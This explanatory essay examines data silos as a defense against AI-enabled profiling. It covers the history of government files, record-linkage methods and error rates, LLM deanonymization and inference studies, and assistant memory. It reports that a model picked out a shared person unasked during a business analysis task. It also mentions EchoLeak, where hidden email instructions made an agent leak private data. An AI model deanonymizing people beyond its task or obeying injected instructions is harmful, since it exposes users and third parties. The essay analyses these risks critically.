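# Data silos as a defense against AI-enabled targeting of citizens

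## What data silos are and what they are meant to prevent

A data silo is a body of personal records that others cannot freely combine with their own because of law, technical design, organization or cost. The term comes from business computing. TechTarget, in its entry *data silo*, compares data controlled by one department to grain closed off on a farm, and notes that companies generally see such silos as a hindrance. Privacy lawyers and civil liberties groups use the same term, but they want to keep data silos in place.

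Governments and companies each hold part of the information about a person. A tax office has her income, a clinic has her illnesses and a phone company has her calls. A profile is the set of facts and guesses about one person that a single holder can use together, and silos keep profiles small. How much protection silos give is a pressing question now that AI systems can easily match records, pick particular people out of a population and write a separate message for each of them.

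### Four kinds of silo

A legal silo exists where a rule forbids sharing data. American tax law, for example, bars federal and state employees from disclosing tax returns, with a few narrow exceptions, as Venzke (2025) explains in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union.

A technical silo exists when outsiders cannot access a system, or when two files share no identifier, a value such as a Social Security number that is unique to one person and lets a computer join records. Venzke gives the example of a tax record for John Henry Doe, a Social Security record for John H. Doe and a state health record for John Doe, which may or may not all belong to the same man.

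An organizational silo consists of separate staff with separate duties. *Keeping your personal data safe*, by former members of 18F, a federal technology team that the government disbanded, describes the working rule that people get access to data only if their job requires it. The Post Office, for example, has no reason to know anyone's salary, even though the tax agency does.

An economic silo is one that somebody could lawfully and feasibly break, but only by spending more than they would gain. A shop could pay clerks to match its customer list against public property registers, but few would earn back the wages.

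Official classifications are similar to this one. The OECD ties the openness of data to legal, technical or financial requirements, and the Scottish Government's *Public sector personal data sharing* groups the barriers as technical, legal and economic. Organizational barriers need a separate category because, as TechTarget points out, silos also form where departments have different goals or compete with one another. Most silos depend on several of these barriers at once, and the barriers fail in different ways, because a legislature can repeal a rule in a day while costs can fall for years without anyone deciding that they should.

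### Selection, tailoring and action

Targeting means using data about individuals to decide whom to act on and how. It consists of selection, which is choosing the people, and tailoring, which is fitting a message's content to its recipient. Targeting leads to an action, such as a message, a denial of benefits or an arrest.

Targeting can involve selecting people without tailoring the message, as when a campaign mails the same leaflet to every registered voter over 65, or tailoring without selecting, as when a chatbot adapts its argument to whoever opens it. Policing is nearly all selection. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities run a platform that combines data from cameras, wireless networks and police checkpoints to flag people as risky, as Barez, Friend and colleagues describe in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, and the police there don't need to persuade the people flagged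 of anything.

### One citizen, five files

Joyce Hadley is an invented person. She is 52, drives a school bus in a mid-sized American town, and appears in the files of five data holders.

| Holder | What its file contains | What the holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | Name, Social Security number, address, employer, income, a deduction for a gift to a civil liberties group | Audit her return or hold back a refund |
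| Health insurer | Name, date of birth, diagnoses, a prescription for depression | Approve or refuse a claim |
| County election office | Name, address, date of birth, party registration, the elections in which she voted | Confirm or cancel her registration |
| Location data company | The movements of a phone, under an advertising ID (a number that marks the phone for advertisers), with no name | Sell advertisers access to phones that visited a given place |
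| Supermarket chain | Loyalty card number, email address, purchases | Send her coupons |

Each data holder can harm Joyce, but only within its own line of business. The tax agency can audit her but doesn't know that she went to a demonstration last spring. The location company has a record of her phone at the demonstration but doesn't know whose phone it is.

A phone recorded at a demonstration spends every night at one address, and the election office has a name and a party for that address. Combining the two files gives the probable name of a demonstrator. The tax file adds her employer, and the insurer's file adds a diagnosis that someone could use to question her fitness to drive a bus.

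Someone with all five files could use them for selection, such as listing the members of the other party in this county who went to the demonstration, live on less than $40,000 a year and take medicine for depression. No single file has enough information to produce that list. The same profile could be used for tailoring, such as sending Joyce a message that voting will not change the price of her prescription, timed for a week when her grocery bill drops. An official with no interest in her opinions could open an audit instead.

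Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) summarizes *The Atlantic*'s interviews with former federal employees, who described hypothetical uses of a merged government file. They said officials could freeze the bank accounts of people behind on federal loans, punish people who had seen a therapist, or combine government files with purchased location data to work out who associates with a critic.

Joyce's records have very different levels of protection. Statutes protect her tax return and most of her medical records. Her voter record has little protection, since campaigns can usually obtain it. Her phone's location trail is protected only by the absence of her name, and the supermarket's own policy governs the data on her purchases. Her phone and voter record may therefore expose her even if her tax return is safe.

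### The National Data Center

The American argument over silos began with a request from economists. Kraus (2013) tells the story in *Statistical Déjà Vu*. In April 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal statistical agencies held more than 600 major datasets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers had trouble learning what existed. The committee asked for a National Data Center that would preserve the data and serve scholars inside and outside government. In December, Edgar Dunn, whom the Bureau of the Budget had hired to review the idea, argued that putting the tapes in one building would achieve little because researchers needed to link the records in one file with those in another. A task force under Carl Kaysen endorsed the center in October 1966.

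By then Congress had held hearings, and the press had turned against the plan. Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, who chaired the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy, accepted that the planners did not intend to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The dangers he listed included errors, malfunctions, misuse by staff or by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. In a sermon at Washington Cathedral, Canon Michael Hamilton said that safeguards last only until bad people gain control and dismantle them, and that a tyrant might one day hold the files. He still thought the country should go ahead with the plan, cautiously.

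In response, Dunn told Congress that a statistical system produces totals and averages, so officials would be little tempted to use it for intelligence work. Kaysen thought the dangers were unlikely enough that the gains in public policy outweighed them. Herman Miller of the Census Bureau pointed out that there had never been a scandal over misuse of census records. These were fair points about the people then in charge, but they did not answer Hamilton's point about their successors. Dunn's plan also weakened his reply, because staff cannot link a person's records without handling data on individuals.

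The Bureau of the Budget scaled back its proposal to a center that would hold only samples and summaries. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing even this smaller center until planners had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy, and by 1970 the bureau had stopped work on it. Technical limits would have slowed the project anyway. In 1967 the Census Bureau had told its advisers that the condition of the records and the state of computers ruled out matching most government statistical files.

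### The 1973 report

Unease about government files outlived the center. A committee of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, began hearing witnesses in 1972 and published its findings the next year as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. It proposed five principles of fair information practice:

- No system of personal records may be secret.
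- People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how its keeper uses it.
- People must have a way to stop a keeper from using information that it obtained for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct a record about themselves.
- Whoever keeps the records must ensure that they are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

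Legal silos come from the principle that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another. A similar principle appears throughout European law, and the German Constitutional Court gave it legal force in its 1983 census judgment.

Few legal silos existed in 1973. The committee found no body of law that gave people general rights over the records about them. It nevertheless thought a "master file" on the whole population was a remote prospect, because merging unrelated files required a common technical structure and enough information to match people with certainty. Organizations also protected their own domains, and programming costs made it uneconomical for investigators to search a credit bureau's files without a specific target. These silos were technical, organizational and economic, and the committee did not want the country to rely on them. It opposed any standard universal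 identifier, asked Congress to restrict the use of the Social Security number, and saw a strong case for discouraging linkage until safeguards were in place.

HEW also gave an example of how selection goes wrong once searching becomes easy. The National Driver Register let each state check applicants for a driver's license against revocations in every other state. Because a search took so little effort, most states found it easier to submit all their applicants than to pick out the suspicious ones. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut to about 500 probable ones. A quarter of those, or 125 people a day, were cases of mistaken identity or otherwise unproven, and at least one state made the applicant prove that no revocation existed. The committee called this "dragnet" behavior, meaning the screening of a whole population to find a few members with particular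 characteristics.

Congress drew heavily on the five principles when it passed the Privacy Act of 1974. According to Congresswoman Trahan's office in *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), the original bill would also have covered private data banks. The final law applies only to federal agencies.

### The case for keeping records apart

Advocates of silos begin with the threat from people who already have access to the data. The HEW committee observed that most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favors for friends. Venzke adds the later cases of a police officer who agreed to search a state database for $5,000 and analysts who looked up former romantic partners. Passwords do not stop people who already have them, but separating the data limits how much they can take. In 18F's example, Agency A collects items 1 to 4 about a person and Agency B collects items 4 to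 7. Once the data is merged, staff at both agencies can see all seven items.

Data silos also make it harder for hackers to steal everything. Today an intruder who wants all the data must break into many systems, or bribe someone at each of them. After a merger, the intruder needs to succeed only once, as 18F's former staff point out. Even a breach at a single agency can affect millions of people. According to Brookings, the one at the government's personnel office that came to light in 2015 affected more than 22 million.

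Silos are also meant to guard against abuse by a later government. Venzke, writing against a March 2025 presidential order to merge federal records, argues that future presidents of both parties could abuse any consolidation one president achieves. Conservatives have also warned against linking the databases, as Tews (2025) does in *The Dangerous Road to a “Master File”*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank.

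Data silos make abuse harder whatever officials intend. A promise to use a merged file well binds at most the person who made it. When files are separate, anyone who wants to abuse them together must first link them, which takes money, staff and time, and gives courts and reporters a chance to notice. This protection is strongest when the records sit in different systems under different people. It is much weaker when the records already share a system and only a rule limits what each user can access, because a later official can quickly waive the rule.

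Some defenders also argue that silos protect fairness. The law chapter *Breaking Down Information Silos with Big Data* credits silos with ensuring that nobody judges a citizen in one field by information from a quite different one. Joyce's employer, for example, should assess her driving without considering her grocery purchases.

Separation makes people give the same facts to one office after another and keeps researchers from finding connections that could improve medicine or schooling. ITIF's *Data Silos Threaten Innovation in Key Sectors, New Report Warns* (2023) reports the Center for Data Innovation's complaint that overly restrictive privacy laws and missing technical standards hold back health care, finance and education. The HEW committee noted that the same obstacles that stop an investigator from compiling dossiers can also stop a journalist from finding out how an agency makes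 its decisions.

### What AI changes, and two doubts

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He warned that powerful AI can turn such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anyone, automatically and for huge numbers of people at once.

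The remark bears on three of the four kinds of silo. Software that reads any file format, guesses which John Doe a record refers to and costs little to run removes much of what made a master file unlikely in 1973. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The AI State is a Surveillance State* that the technical obstacle the HEW committee relied on no longer holds. The remark doesn't apply to legal silos, because a forbidden disclosure is still illegal however capable the model is. Amodei's complaint was that the law has gaps where the data are for sale. Not everyone agrees that the gaps are serious. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department has sufficient policy on AI and that the quarrel had more to do with personalities and politics. Amodei's statement was also a negotiating position, and he asserted the capability without demonstrating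 it.

Data silos may be easy to bypass. Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, calls the defeat of the National Data Center a pyrrhic victory because Congress feared the state but paid little attention to business, leaving private companies to become the chief custodians of Americans' data. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, likewise describe a vacuum where a central state system might have been. Holt goes too far in suggesting that the decision created the problem, since shops and credit bureaus had their own reasons to collect data and a center for statisticians would not have stopped them. Still, keeping two agencies' records separate achieves little if either agency can buy the equivalent of the other's records, or if a model can guess the missing facts from the data it already has.

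The other doubt is that personal data may add little to persuasion. If one well-made message persuades people about as well as messages written for each of them, keeping Joyce's records from a campaign does little to protect her opinions. It would still protect her from being singled out, because an official who wants the names of the people at a demonstration has to get them from data, however persuasive AI is.

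## How separate records are joined into one profile

Joyce Hadley's five files have no identifier in common. To join them into one profile, someone must first decide which records in different datasets belong to the same person, a task statisticians call record linkage.

Linking two files is easy when both carry the same identifier. Without one, a computer has to match records by details such as names, birth dates and addresses, any of which may be misspelled, out of date or common to thousands of people.

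### From raw files to candidate pairs

Joining records starts with cleaning the data so that fields can be compared. In a lawsuit over a Texas law that required voters to show photo ID, researchers working for the Justice Department compared about 13 million voter registrations with 25 million state ID records to find voters who lacked an ID. *ADGN* (2017), their account of the method, shows that much of the work was cleaning. The researchers put names in capitals and removed apostrophes, hyphens and spaces, so that O'Conner became OCONNER. They cut each address down to a street number and ZIP code, because one office writes "First Street" and another "1st St." They also removed placeholder values, such as the Social Security number 111111111.

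The next step, blocking, reduces the number of pairs to compare. A file of 300 million records and another of 1.2 billion yield 360 quadrillion possible pairs. *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014) uses this example to explain why the Census Bureau compares only records that have something in common. The bureau starts with narrow blocks and widens them. For someone at 123 Main Street, Apartment A, in Washington, the first search covers that apartment and the last covers every address whose ZIP code begins with 200.

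If the address search fails, the system tries names. For Seymour Henderson, born on March 9, 1956, it first looks for records with a similar-sounding name and exactly that birth date. Its loosest pass accepts any first name beginning with "Se" and last name beginning with "He", if the month and year of birth match. A later search swaps first and last names in case a clerk typed them into the wrong boxes. The bureau had also recently added a search through relatives, which can find people whose own details are poor. If the system has identified Howard and Beth but not Kenny, who lives with them, it gathers every address on record for Howard and Beth and looks for Kenny at those addresses.

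### The Fellegi–Sunter score

To score the pairs that remain, the bureau uses a method that Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, put on a mathematical footing. Each field has two probabilities:

- **m** is the chance that the field agrees if the two records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. It is high for sex and tiny for a full birth date.

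A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds that the records match. Adding the score to the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before the fields are compared, gives the base-2 logarithm of the odds after the comparison.

In an illustrative example, a holder has Joyce's surname, birth date and sex, and searches for her in a file of 10 million people in which she appears once. The u for birth dates assumes that they are spread evenly over 70 years, or 25,550 days.

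| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/25,550 | about 24,800 | 14.6 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.0 |
| All three | | | about 46.6 million | 25.5 |

The prior odds are 1 to 10 million, or about −23.3 bits. The total is 2.2 bits, or odds of about 4.7 to 1, so a record that agrees on all three fields is Joyce's about 82% of the time.

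Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10 million people, about 10,000 strangers share Joyce's surname, and 5,000 of them are women. With 25,550 possible birth dates, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that one of those women has the same date of birth as Joyce.

If both files also hold the last four digits of her Social Security number (m 0.98, u 0.0001), agreement adds 13.3 bits and raises the odds to more than 45,000 to 1.

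The result depends heavily on who the person is. If Joyce's surname were Smith, which almost 1 in 100 Texas voters has (u = 0.0094), it would be weaker evidence, and the probability would drop from 82% to about 33%. If she had married and changed her name in only one file, the odds of a true match would fall to about 1 to 4,000, and the system would almost certainly miss her. In that case, four matching digits would raise the probability to about 71%.

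Adding the bits is valid only if agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another, both among records that match and among records that don't. Real fields often violate this condition. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) points out that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than average to have the same last name, because names vary by ethnicity. In the Texas voter file, 1,914 people are called Maria Garcia. The simple sum overstates the evidence for a match in such cases. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020), a review of the field, describes one comparison in which modeling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were weak but made little difference when they were strong.

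### Thresholds and merging

Someone must then decide what score is high enough to link two records. Fellegi and Sunter's rule links the pair, leaves it unlinked, or marks it as a possible link, which a clerk usually reviews. The rule keeps the rates of wrong links and missed links at chosen levels while leaving as few pairs as possible undecided.

Benjamin Tepping proposed in 1968 to choose instead by expected loss, as Binette and Steorts explain. Joyce's odds of 4.7 to 1 justify a link if a wrong link does less than 4.7 times as much harm as a missed one. A supermarket would accept those odds when deciding whether to send a coupon, but a police force should not accept them when deciding whom to arrest. The holder of the records sets the threshold, while the person in the file bears much of the harm from a wrong link, so an agency that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too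 low.

In the last step, the system merges the linked records into one and resolves any conflicts, such as two different addresses. If record A belongs with B, and B with C, then A belongs with C, so one wrong link can combine two people's records in one profile.

Computers were already linking records in 1959, when Howard Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records at ten records a minute. Binette and Steorts report that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong. The main change since then has been speed. By 2015 the Texas researchers could run one pass over their tens of millions of records in less than half an hour. Language models can now also sometimes connect a person's writings that have no common field.

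### Withholding an identifier

The example shows that a missing Social Security number works well as a technical silo, because matching records without it is uncertain. Some governments, such as Austria's, apply the same idea by giving each sector of the administration a different number for the same person.

Removing Social Security numbers does little to prevent matching if the other fields stay. About half of the Texas voter records contained a full Social Security number, so researchers could use it to check a method that ignored the number. The method required exact agreement on at least three of four fields: address, birth date, gender and name. It found 97.5% of the matches that the number had found. Each combination of fields they used was unique for more than 99% of voters.

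An address is especially revealing. The most common pairing of street number and ZIP code in the Texas file, number 6 in ZIP code 77381, belongs to 558 of 7.9 million voters, or about 1 in 14,000. Two records are therefore no more likely to share an address by chance than to share four digits of a Social Security number, though people move and relatives live together. *Statistical Assessment of Record Linkage in the Estimation of the Citizen Voting-Age Population* (Brown 2023), a Census Bureau presentation, also concludes that address is the key to reliable linkage when there is no Social Security number.

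Less detailed data are harder to match to a person. *ADGN* found that correct matches are highly unlikely when records give only a birth year and omit names. In Joyce's case, replacing her birth date with her birth year would cut the probability of a correct match from 82% to about 1%, even if the record kept her surname.

A Social Security number that one agency withholds may also be for sale. Layne and colleagues used 2010 files from two commercial vendors that sold these numbers with names and addresses. The Census Bureau verified the numbers on about 211 million records from one vendor and 180 million from the other.

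### Identity graphs

Most businesses don't have their customers' Social Security numbers, so the advertising industry has built other ways to match records. One is the identity graph, a database that stores identifiers, such as email addresses and phones, and evidence that particular ones belong to the same person or household.

Apple and Google give each phone an advertising ID, which apps can read and pass on along with the phone's location. Any app that has both the ID and the owner's login can link the ID to a name. Owners can reset or disable the ID, and since 2021 Apple has made apps ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps.

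Hashing an email address turns it into a fixed string of characters that is impractical to convert back. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies can use hashed addresses to link their records on common customers, much as they would use a shared number, without showing each other their lists. Hashing hides an address from someone who doesn't already have it, but a company that does have it can hash its own list and look for the same strings.

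Household addresses link people who live in one place. They also link devices to those people, because a phone is usually at its owner's home overnight and the laptops and televisions in a home usually share one internet connection. These links are guesses, and they can easily mix up a woman's records with those of her daughter or the previous tenant.

Suppose Joyce logs in to the supermarket's app with the email address on her loyalty card, and the app reads her phone's advertising ID. That login links her purchases to the location company's record of the demonstration. If she has ever ordered a delivery, her address also links them to the voter file, which lists her party, and none of these links requires her Social Security number.

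Joining records through a chain of links is powerful but error-prone. If each of four links is right nine times in ten, the whole chain is right only about two times in three. An advertiser can tolerate that because a mistake wastes one advertisement, so it has little reason to pay for more accurate links. Citizens are at risk when somebody uses the same linked records to decide whom to investigate, because a mistake can then direct an investigation at the wrong person.

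### Wrong matches

The linkage error rate depends mostly on the quality of the fields. Layne and colleagues tested this by taking records whose Social Security numbers the bureau had verified, deleting the numbers, and checking whether each search still found the right person.

| Records | Search | Records left without a link | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | Name, birth date, sex and address | 1.2% | 0.005% |
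| Medicare | Name, birth date and sex | 6.9% | 0.26% |
| Commercial vendor 1 | Name, birth date, sex and address | 17% | 0.19% |
| Commercial vendor 1 | Name, birth date and sex | 53% | 4.2% |
| Commercial vendor 2 | Looser search on birth date and name | 64% | 6.6% |

Layne and colleagues call the two highest error rates "deceptive" because few records reach those searches in normal use. The commercial data were also poor: the first vendor gave no day of birth, and the second left half of its birth date fields incomplete. The figures therefore overstate the errors in the bureau's own statistics, but they are a better guide to what happens when someone joins purchased data that lacks good addresses. Even the commercial address search, with an error rate under 0.2%, attached about 322,000 records to the wrong person.

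Linkage errors affect some groups more than others. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, a study of children's intensive care records in England, found that the national linkage method made false matches at a rate of 0.2% and missed 4.1% of true ones, with ethnic minority patients more affected. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that linking English birth records to mothers' records produced 71,884 true matches, while 636 babies were linked to the wrong mother and 297 were not linked. Non-White babies were overrepresented among the errors. Babies with a medical condition were too, making up 30% of the missed matches but 9% of the correct ones.

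*Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* matched 94% of Scottish census records to a health number, but only 83% of those in the category "Other Ethnic group". *Data Linkage*, a 2010 review, looked at 14 studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities, and five found no difference.

In Brown's American results, linkage is more frequent and more reliable for White, non-Hispanic and older people, more frequent for citizens, and better in richer neighborhoods. These groups tend to move less, which may be one cause of the difference. In the score, m is lower for people whose addresses and names change or whose records contain more mistakes, so a system that uses one m for everybody will misjudge them.

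A missed match may protect people by keeping their profiles incomplete, but it harms them when an office treats the absence of a match as evidence against them. The Texas researchers found no acceptable ID for 3.6% of White registered voters, 5.7% of Hispanic ones and 7.5% of Black ones. Much of that gap probably reflects real differences in who holds an ID. But when the researchers required name, address and birth date all to agree, as a strict poll worker might, the number of voters without a match in the state's ID file rose to 1.9 million, about three times as many as before. One of these voters was Senator Phil Gramm, whom the ID file listed as W. Phillip Gramm. Venzke recounts that California's unemployment system froze or delayed payments to millions of people, often because typos, hyphens, nicknames or names too long for the database caused faulty matching.

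Small error rates matter most in a search for something rare. If an official checks 10 million people against a list of 1,000 suspects, and one innocent person in 10,000 matches by mistake, the search produces about 1,000 wrong names and at most 1,000 right ones. In NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), law professor Michael Morse raised a similar objection to a count of 24,000 noncitizens among 128 million voter records. He argued that such a small share is consistent with errors in the matching and in the citizenship records.

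## What language models can find out without joining databases

Record linkage by the Fellegi–Sunter method needs two files with fields to compare. Much of what people reveal about themselves is in forum posts, film reviews, interviews and private chats, which have no such fields. Until recently, a person had to read this text to learn anything from it. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now read it for very little money.

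A profile of someone can form even if nobody merges databases. A language model can work out who wrote an anonymous text, or guess facts about a person that aren't in any file. People also build profiles of themselves when they give their records to an AI assistant with memory.

### Naming the writer of an anonymous text

Many people write public posts online under invented names. A pseudonym acts as a silo between the posts and the writer's identity, as much because of the work needed to unmask the writer as because of technical barriers. That work can take a skilled investigator hours, so few would go to the trouble for an ordinary user.

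Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much of this protection remains. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose user pages linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized what each user had posted and removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. They then gave the result to an AI agent, a model that can search the web and take many steps on its own. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. It cost $1 to $4 per person, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

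Precision is the share of the names given that are right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. Recall is the share of all the people sought whom the system names correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. A system that answers only when its confidence is high has higher precision and lower recall. High recall is bad for people who want to stay hidden, and low precision is bad for people whom the system mistakes for somebody else.

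Lermen and colleagues also set three matching tasks with fixed pools of candidates. They compared language models with an older method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov developed to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The table gives recall at 99% precision.

| Task | People sought | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn member's Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
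| Match a Reddit user's comments to the same user's comments after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in the main film forum to posts in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

In the LinkedIn task, the language models found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found about one person. In the film task they found only about 270 of nearly 10,000. The LinkedIn task was easier because Hacker News users mention employers, cities and schools, which LinkedIn also lists. The film task gave the system only opinions about films, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People who write more are easier to find. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films, recall was 17.0%, and it reached 48.1% if the searcher accepted 90% precision.

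General-purpose models can also repeat attacks that used to need specialists. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reused the Netflix data, which the company had published without subscribers' names. In the sparsest test, each method had to find a person among 1,000 from two of their ratings, with dates wrong by up to three weeks and some scores off by a star. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the older method.

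That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. The older method reached 60.2% when the researchers let it tolerate larger errors in the dates, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%. With eight known ratings, every method scored above 97%. The bigger change is in labor, because Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm for the task, while Ko and colleagues gave the models instructions in plain language.

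The researchers also tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. From 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, an agent made 10 identifications that the researchers could confirm. Anyone who links a history to a name can also see that person's searches about illness, debt or family trouble. The agent had less success with everyday chats, identifying only one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations, a member of the researchers' own group.

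A model may identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in at most 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average from 77% to 7%. The tables had only ten rows each, which made the link easy to see, but an analyst with no interest in anyone's identity could still join records by accident.

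### How many people a model could find

Most of these tests favor the searcher. The Hacker News users had published their own names, and Lermen and colleagues accept that more cautious people would be harder to find. In the three matching tasks, every person sought was among the candidates, which a real searcher cannot count on.

The same problem arises when an official checks millions of people against a short list of suspects. Suppose a system correctly names 45% of the people in its pool, and gives a wrong name for 0.5% of people whether they are in it or not. If everyone is in the pool, 99% of the names it gives are correct, but if only 100 people out of 10,000 are, that falls to 47%.

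A searcher can reduce false matches by requiring more confidence before naming someone. Lermen and colleagues estimate that models would still find 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. To reach that precision, the models could name the wrong person for no more than about one in a million users without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such users, too few to establish whether the estimate is right.

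*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows that language models can identify some people much more easily than others. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page. The five best setups identified 47% to 48% of them. They also searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews about work, which Anthropic had released without names, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, since they had no list of correct answers. Joyce Hadley, who drives a school bus and has no web page about her career, is probably closer to the people in the work interviews, while a scientist, a company founder or a well-known local activist is closer to the Reddit users.

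Deleting names does little to protect people whom a model can identify. Wen and Li took a sample of interviewees that models had already identified and masked the names in their interviews. For 85.3% of them, at least one model still identified the person. Three models named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. For the six strongest setups with web search, keeping only the answers that the models rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

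Safeguards at AI companies are unlikely to prevent this. Two of the five best setups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about detecting misuse of the others, because each step on its own looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

### Guessing what no file records

Inference means guessing a trait from data that do not state it, and it works even when the data holder already knows the person's name. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats among 3,511 people who had stated their party on the site Debate.org and about 2,000 Reddit users. They classified the Reddit users by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and left out the comments in those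 two forums.

Their measure, macro F1, combines precision and recall and averages the result over the two parties. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. Given a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. The best conventional classifiers, which the researchers trained on labeled examples, scored 0.612 and 0.579. GPT-4o's lead is small, but it needed no training examples for the task, so someone without a labeled dataset or a data scientist could make the same kind of predictions.

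Combining a user's texts helped much more. Using the model's most confident guesses, the score for Reddit users reached 0.799 on posts outside political forums, or roughly four people in five, and the score on Debate.org reached 0.685. Posts about religion, economics or health revealed more than posts about sports or fashion, and the revealing words included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift".

These people were easier to classify than most because they had declared a party or were popular in a partisan forum, and they wrote in English about American life. Even with a score near 0.8, a model would misclassify about 2,000 people in a town of 10,000 split evenly between the parties.

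Laws that protect recorded facts may not cover such guesses because they bind whoever holds the record. American tax law stops the tax agency from disclosing Joyce's income, but nobody breaks that law when a company estimates her income from her job and neighborhood. Similarly, her insurer's duty to keep her diagnosis secret does not apply when a model infers from her posts about not sleeping that she may be depressed.

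The right to inspect and correct a record has a similar problem. A model can produce a guess whenever someone asks and store nothing between requests, and Joyce would then have no file to correct. A list of protected facts can also be too narrow. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of the notes that ChatGPT keeps about its users, gives the example of a note that a user fears failure, especially in career decisions. It argues that categories of legally sensitive data do not capture such psychological information. The gap is widest in laws that protect particular records, as many American laws do. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include a guess.

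### Assistants that hold the whole profile

No rule stops people from giving an assistant their own bank statements, emails and test results. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also have memory features.

Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who donated their histories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request from the user. About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information such as wishes, beliefs or feelings. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive facts unless the user asked.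 The percentages on content are approximate because a model classified the memories, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

AI agents can collect more information than a chatbot learns from conversation, because they fetch records and act on them. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the American think tank New America, describes a common technical standard that lets agents connect to calendars, email, medical services and banks. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist, and the assistant later uses the earlier request to recommend insurance coverage while she applies for disability accommodations.

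New America argues that a tool designed to combine data as needed strains purpose limitation, the rule against using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, because nobody can list the tool's purposes in advance. Consent also weakens, because one request may set off actions in services the user never sees.

In May 2026 OpenAI let American subscribers to its Pro plan connect ChatGPT to their accounts at any of more than 12,000 financial institutions. According to the technology site Thurrott, the company said ChatGPT could combine financial data with what users had shared about their "goals, lifestyle, and priorities". An assistant with this access and a year of Joyce's chats could hold information on her income, her prescription and her politics, which are split among three different holders in her five files.

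A joined profile also attracts thieves. New America describes EchoLeak, an incident in which instructions hidden in an email made an agent leak private information from earlier conversations.

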